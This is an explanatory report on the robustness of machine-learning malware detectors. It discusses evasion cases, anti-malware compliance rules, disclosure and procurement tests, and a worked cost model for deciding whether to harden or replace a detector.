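The vendors' reply is sound for a single missed file, such as the first copy of Bad Rabbit, because a signature is an adequate remedy. The researchers' argument is sound for a method that works on many unrelated malicious programs and that the vendor can correct in the product. The Cylance bypass meets both conditions, since the same added text disguised most of the malware tried and BlackBerry was able to change its model. It would be reasonable to report such methods as vulnerabilities and to treat single missed files as ordinary detection work.

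Some cases would remain hard to classify. Kaspersky's research model was vulnerable mainly to attacks designed separately for each file, but a tool that automated such attacks would be a general method, even if its results all looked different. The weakness in VU#425163 is also general, but vendors can only reduce it, not eliminate it. A public warning about it is therefore useful, but a repair deadline would make little sense.

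### Rules that require anti-malware

Other rules require organisations to use anti-malware software, which creates steady demand for detectors. These rules differ in how easily an organisation can choose an alternative.

PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, requires companies that handle card data to install anti-malware on all their systems except those that a periodic evaluation finds are not at risk. The software must detect "all known types of malware", a demanding requirement that does not mention disguised versions. Companies can use continuous behavioural analysis instead of regular scans. Since version 4.0, they can also meet many of the standard's objectives in their own way if they document the method and an assessor tests it. A company could try to justify allow-listing on this basis, but that would take considerably more work than installing anti-virus.

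NIST's SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls for American federal agencies, calls for protection against malicious code that uses signatures, other methods or both. An optional addition has agencies check that the product detects and reports harmless test code. Passing this test shows that the product is switched on, but not that it resists evasion. Allow-listing is a separate control in the standard sets for moderate-impact and high-impact systems, so agencies normally need it as well as malicious-code protection on those systems. They can adjust the sets and use compensating controls if they justify the change.

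Cyber Essentials, a certification scheme backed by the British government, is the most flexible of the three. For each device, an organisation can choose either anti-malware software or an allow-list of approved applications. A company with stable servers can therefore replace malware detection on them with an allow-list without asking for an exception.

None of these rules rewards a more robust detector. A company that buys anti-virus only to pass an assessment has no reason to pay extra for one, because it would pass with a fragile product too.

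### Disclosure, procurement tests and researcher access

The European Union justifies the Cyber Resilience Act partly on the grounds that buyers know too little about products to choose secure ones. Anti-virus buyers similarly lack information about robustness. A disclosure rule could require vendors to publish a worst-case detection rate together with the false positive rate, the attacks tried, the attacker's assumed knowledge and the number of queries allowed. Without those details, a vendor could advertise 99% robustness after testing only against an unrealistic attack.

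Even a detailed disclosure could mislead if vendors chose the attacks. The hardened Android detectors of McFadden and colleagues resisted attacks built from familiar code fragments but missed most attacks once the attacker could also use new fragments. An outside tester should choose at least some of the attacks, keep them secret until the test, and change them regularly, because vendors will train on any that become public.

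Procurement offers a quicker route than new legislation. On matters the Act covers, national governments cannot add their own cybersecurity conditions for selling a product. But the European Union explicitly lets any buyer, public or private, set stricter requirements for the products it buys. Member states can also impose stricter rules on products used by essential organisations, such as energy suppliers. A health ministry could therefore make an adaptive test a condition of its next anti-virus contract.

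Such a test would give a skilled team a fixed number of working days to get malware past the complete product, including its cloud service. The vendor would have to use the same settings as in normal use, since it could otherwise raise the product's sensitivity for the test and lower it afterwards. The sample of altered files must also be large enough to distinguish between similar products. If a product catches 90% of 200 unrelated files, the margin of error is about four percentage points either way, which is too wide to distinguish it reliably from a product that catches 92%. Few small companies could afford such a test, but public bodies could share the cost and publish the results.

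Independent researchers could do some of the same work, but Fleshman and colleagues found that some licences forbid naming the product in a published comparison. Governments could refuse to buy products with such terms, or the law could protect researchers who give the vendor time to respond before publishing. The Cyber Resilience Act will require vendors to have a policy for receiving vulnerability reports, but a vendor that does not count evasion as a vulnerability could leave it out of the policy.

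Criminals can already obtain ordinary copies of a product, as the attacker Sophos discovered had done, so the fear that they will exploit wider access is a weak reason to restrict those copies. It is a much stronger reason to restrict training data or models that exist only in the cloud. Vendors could let vetted researchers run a limited number of queries against those models on the vendors' own computers, so that the researchers can measure robustness without taking a copy.

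## Comparing the costs of hardening and replacement

An adaptive procurement test would measure how often a product misses disguised malware. The buyer would still have to weigh those misses against false alarms, running costs and the disruption of changing products. A small model shows how these factors combine. All the numbers in its examples are invented.

### A small decision model

Let a be the share of attacks that someone has adapted to the detector in use. If the detector misses a share p of ordinary attacks and a share q of adapted ones, its overall miss rate is

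m = (1 − a)p + aq

The yearly cost of a product is then

C = NLm + Fc + R + S/T

Here N is the number of attacks a year and L is the average loss from a successful one. F is the number of false alarms a year, c is the cost of each, and R is the yearly cost of running the product. S is the one-off cost of switching to the product, spread over the T years the buyer expects to keep it.

Suppose a company with 5,000 computers faces 1,000 attacks a year and loses €10,000 to each one that succeeds. It can keep its current detector, adopt a more robust one or introduce an allow-list. The last four columns give its yearly losses from successful attacks.

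| | Ordinary attacks missed | Adapted attacks missed | a = 0 | a = 5% | a = 20% | a = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current detector | 2% | 60% | €0.20m | €0.49m | €1.36m | €3.10m |
| Robust detector | 6% | 10% | €0.60m | €0.62m | €0.68m | €0.80m |
| Allow-list | 1% | 3% | €0.10m | €0.11m | €0.14m | €0.20m |

The robust detector could be a hardened version of the current one or a new design. Hardening usually has a low switching cost S, but the vendor has to repeat the training with each update, which adds to R.

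The robust detector's miss rate is 4 percentage points higher on ordinary attacks and 50 points lower on adapted ones. It therefore misses fewer attacks overall when a, the share of attacks that are adapted, exceeds 4 / (4 + 50), or about 7.4%. Other costs raise this break-even point, for example to 11.1% if the switch costs €1 million and the company keeps the new detector for five years.

If a better design comes out after two years and the company switches again, the break-even point is 16.7%. *Cyber-Security Investment in the Context of Disruptive Technologies* (2021) points out that standard models of security spending leave out this question of timing, so it extends one of them to cover new technology that displaces established products.

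The allow-list misses the fewest attacks at every value of a, so the case against it depends on the legitimate programs it blocks. At a = 20%, it saves €0.54 million a year compared with the robust detector. If each wrongly blocked program costs €30 in staff time, 18,000 extra blocks a year, or fewer than four per computer, cancel that advantage. If no attacks are adapted, about 3,300 blocks cancel its advantage over the current detector.

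### Which measurements change the choice

The break-even point between the two detectors depends on all four miss rates. This table varies one rate at a time and excludes switching costs.

| Change to the example | Robust detector misses fewer attacks if a exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 7.4% |
| Robust detector misses 4% of ordinary attacks, not 6% | 3.8% |
| Robust detector misses 10% of ordinary attacks, not 6% | 13.8% |
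| Current detector misses 30% of adapted attacks, not 60% | 16.7% |
| Robust detector misses 55% of adapted attacks, not 10% | 44.4% |

The last row matters most because a detector can look robust until someone tries a new attack. This happened with the hardened Android detectors described earlier once the attacker could draw on new code. A buyer who relied on tests with familiar attacks would badly misjudge the break-even point.

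Ordinary product tests do not give a miss rate for adapted attacks. In SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2026), six business products scored between 96% and 100% for protection, and all six scored 100% for handling legitimate software. Such results barely separate the products.

A small test would be enough for a rough estimate of that rate. A tester needs only about 20 adapted attacks per product to reliably distinguish a 60% miss rate from a 10% one, compared with about 370 ordinary attacks to distinguish 2% from 6%. But each adapted attack requires far more skilled work than an ordinary one.

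### Published figures for the costs

Estimates of L differ widely. Infosecurity Magazine's *The Average Cost of a Data Breach Rises to $5 Million* (2026) reports an average cost of $4.99 million (£3.75 million) from IBM's 2026 study of 602 organisations that had suffered data breaches. In DSIT's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), a British government study, the median business put the cost of its most disruptive breach or attack at £0. Even the 95th percentile was £4,000 for businesses overall and £10,000 for medium and large businesses.

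The two studies count different events. Most of the British incidents were phishing attempts, many of which did no damage, and DSIT warns that its survey cannot measure rare, very expensive incidents well. The model needs the average loss, which can depend mostly on those rare incidents. If 99 successful attacks cost €1,000 each and one costs €901,000, the average is €10,000, ten times the median.

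The cost of false alarms is also uncertain. *Your SOC Is Investigating Less Than Half Its Alerts Every Day* (TechSpective, 2026) reports on a survey by the research firm Ponemon Institute, in which the average organisation received 4,330 security alerts a day and investigated 37% of them. Seven people handled the alerts, so if they did nothing else for eight hours, they had about two minutes for each one they investigated. A company that sells software for this work paid for the survey, but Techzine gives similar figures for 2025, with 2,992 alerts a day and 63% left unaddressed.

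Two minutes of staff time costs far less than €30. But a wrongly blocked program also interrupts the person using it, and if there are too many false alarms to read, staff can miss a real attack. AI may reduce the cost of investigation. In Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025), analysts worked through simulated cases 45–61% faster with an AI assistant, though the study tested only one vendor's product.

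AV-Comparatives' *Endpoint Prevention and Response (EPR) Test 2025* (2025) is the closest published match to the model. The laboratory ran 50 targeted attacks against each of 12 products and estimated what each product would cost a company with 5,000 computers over five years. It added the list price to the costs of breaches, false alarms and delays to users' work. It counted a complete breach as $4.4 million and assigned a higher cost to attacks stopped late than to those stopped early.

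False alarms can account for most of the calculated cost. ESET's total was $2,132 per computer. By the laboratory's formula, $152 of this was for the product, $660 for breaches and $1,320 for two or three false alerts during the test. Those alerts added $6.6 million to the company's bill, enough to pay for 220,000 false alarms at $30 each. To set the charge, AV-Comparatives took a 2015 estimate of what companies waste on inaccurate alerts, adjusted it for inflation and multiplied it according to the number of false alerts. Without any charge for false alarms, ESET would move from ninth place to sixth.

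The formula leaves out the cost of switching, and published figures for it are hard to find. A buyer would have to estimate the staff time for testing, installation and training, plus the cost of any period when it pays for both products. Price alone can matter as much as robustness. For 5,000 computers, the most expensive product in the test cost about $395,000 a year more than the cheapest.

### How much to spend

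In 2002, Gordon and Loeb proposed a well-known economic rule for security budgets. They modelled a company that can reduce its chance of a breach by spending more, with each extra euro buying less protection than the one before, so the company should spend until the next euro no longer saves a euro of expected losses. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) explains that, for the two kinds of breach function they studied, the best amount never exceeds 1/e, or about 37%, of the expected loss without the investment.

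In the example, the current detector's expected loss at a = 20% is €1.36 million, so the rule would limit extra spending to about €0.5 million a year. But the rule suits a budget that a company can adjust gradually, and a choice between products is all or nothing. If the allow-list cost €0.9 million a year to run, including the cost of blocked programs, it would exceed that limit and still leave the company €0.32 million better off.

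The Gordon–Loeb rule also assumes a fixed threat. *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022) adds an attacker who adjusts their investment in response to the defence. In that model, the Gordon–Loeb amount is often too low, and a defender may reasonably spend up to the whole potential loss.

### Why adapted attacks may become more common

Attackers can reuse an adapted program against everyone who has the same detector, so a popular detector gives them more reason to adapt. Suppose adapting malware costs an attacker €5,000, and each successful attack earns €1,000. Against the current detector, adaptation raises the success rate from 2% to 60%. This adds an average of €580 per target, so the attacker profits with nine or more targets. Against the robust detector, adaptation raises the success rate only from 6% to 10%, so the attacker needs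 more than 125 targets to profit.

If AI agents cut the cost of adaptation to €500, the attacker needs one target with the current detector or 13 with the robust one.

A buyer should therefore not treat the value of a as fixed. A little-known product may do well partly because few attackers have studied it, and this advantage can disappear as the product gains customers. In the first table, a rise in a from 5% to 20% costs a user of the current detector €0.87 million a year but a user of the robust one only €0.06 million. Comparing both detectors at the same value of a may also undervalue the robust one, since attackers have less to gain from adapting to it. Attackers may instead turn to stolen passwords, which no malware detector would stop.

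### One weakness shared by many customers

The model uses average losses, so it doesn't distinguish scattered failures from simultaneous ones. *CyberInsecurity* (2003) warned that Microsoft's dominance of operating systems left most of the world's computers vulnerable to the same viruses at the same time. The same reasoning applies to a popular malware detector.

Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious breach in a given year. If the breaches are independent, about ten companies are breached. If all the companies share one weakness, there may instead be a 1% chance that attackers breach all 1,000. The average number of breaches is ten in both cases. But suppose specialists can help only 50 companies promptly, at a cost of €10,000 each, and the others lose €40,000 each while they wait. The expected cost is then about €100,000 for independent breaches and €385,000 for the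 shared weakness.

An individual buyer has little reason to count this extra cost, because most of it falls on other customers, but a government or an insurer does. Either could encourage organisations to use different products, although diversity brings costs such as extra training and administration. *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk* (2011) compares the benefits and costs of diversity and sets out conditions under which the benefits are greater.

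Using two products within one company can increase some risks. If each has an independent 1% chance of a serious weakness, the chance that both have one falls to 0.01%, but the chance that at least one does rises to 1.99%. A second product therefore helps against an outage that would otherwise stop every computer, but not against an attacker who needs only one computer to steal the company's data. *Quantifying Cybersecurity Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (2021) notes that people commonly assume diversity improves security, but that nobody had properly measured whether it does.

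### Evidence that would justify each course

To justify hardening, a vendor should show that the hardened detector misses fewer adapted attacks than the old one at the same false positive rate. Testers must attack the hardened detector directly, using material the vendor did not train on. AV-Comparatives' *EDR Detection Validation 2026* (2026) covers part of this, since it assesses both how much noise a product generates and which steps of an attack it detects.

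The gain must also last through updates. If the robust detector's miss rate for adapted attacks rises steadily from 10% to 40% over a year, it averages 25%, which raises the break-even point from 7.4% to 10.3%. Testers should therefore repeat the adaptive attacks after several months of normal updates.

Replacement needs stronger evidence than hardening because it costs more to reverse. First, there should be evidence that retraining does not fix the current detector. If a vendor retrains it several times and new attacks succeed about as often each time, more retraining is unlikely to help. Second, there should be evidence that the replacement does better in a trial of the whole system, including blocked programs, support work and intrusions by other routes. A proof that an attacker cannot evade one component is not enough.

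*Evidence-based cybersecurity policy* (2024) reviewed 18 studies of real organisations and found no randomised trials and very little evidence comparing specific products. How well an organisation ran a security measure seemed to matter more than whether it had the measure. Reducing the number of exposed services and installing security updates quickly were most strongly linked to fewer incidents. A company might therefore benefit more from spending its budget for a new detector on those tasks, although the studies show only correlations.

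### A staged trial

A commissioned laboratory test can help a company compare products. SE Labs' *Security Evaluation Test Report* (2025) describes a test of two products on one organisation's standard computers, with 125 attacks against each, some of them disguised. One product stopped all 125 and the other stopped 121, with no false positives from either. Three of the four failures gave the attacker complete control. However, two equally good products would differ by this much by chance about one time in eight, and the testers used prepared disguises instead of adapting them to each product.

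Field trials can reveal problems that laboratory tests miss. For *Technological and Human Factors of Malware Attacks* (2018), Lalonde Lévesque, Chiasson and colleagues gave 50 people laptops with the same anti-virus product and monitored them for four months. Each month, the researchers checked the laptops for malware the product had missed. The product detected 95 threats and missed 20, a detection rate of 83%, or 92% if the missed programs that were merely unwanted are excluded. Laboratory tests of the product in the same period reported rates of 98% and 99%.

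The trial had no comparison group, took place in 2011–12 and involved few threats, so its exact figures are weak evidence about current products. Its methods are still useful. Participants gave informed consent, two university committees reviewed the risks, and the researchers looked for missed malware without relying on the product's own records.

A trial that could decide between hardening and replacement might have four stages:

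1. In an isolated laboratory, a skilled team attacks the current product, a hardened version and the proposed replacement. Each gets the same number of working days and has to meet the same limit on false alarms.
2. The replacement runs in record-only mode on ordinary computers for three months, long enough to include routine software updates. Staff count the legitimate programs it would have blocked.
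3. The company randomly assigns some offices to the replacement and others to the hardened product for a year. Investigators who do not work for either vendor examine intrusions in both groups and search regularly for missed malware.
4. A new team repeats the laboratory attacks on the updated products, using methods that the vendors have not seen.

The first and last stages measure miss rates for adapted attacks, the second measures wrongly blocked programs, and the third measures losses, support costs and the share of real attacks that are adapted. Randomising whole offices is better than randomising individual computers, because malware can spread within an office. Every office keeps some protection throughout, and a serious outage or a rise in intrusions should end the trial early.

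One company may not see enough attacks to tell which detector misses fewer. With 500 attacks on each group and the example's miss rates at a = 20%, the current detector would let through about 68 and the robust one 34, a clear difference. With 25 attacks on each group, the expected numbers are 3.4 and 1.7, and chance could easily reverse their order, so smaller organisations would need to pool their results.

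The company should decide in advance which results would lead to each choice. It could harden its current product if the improvement holds up against the final attacks and the replacement costs more overall, or switch if new attacks still defeat the hardened product and the offices using the replacement have lower total costs. It should compare servers and laptops separately, since allow-listing suits servers much better.
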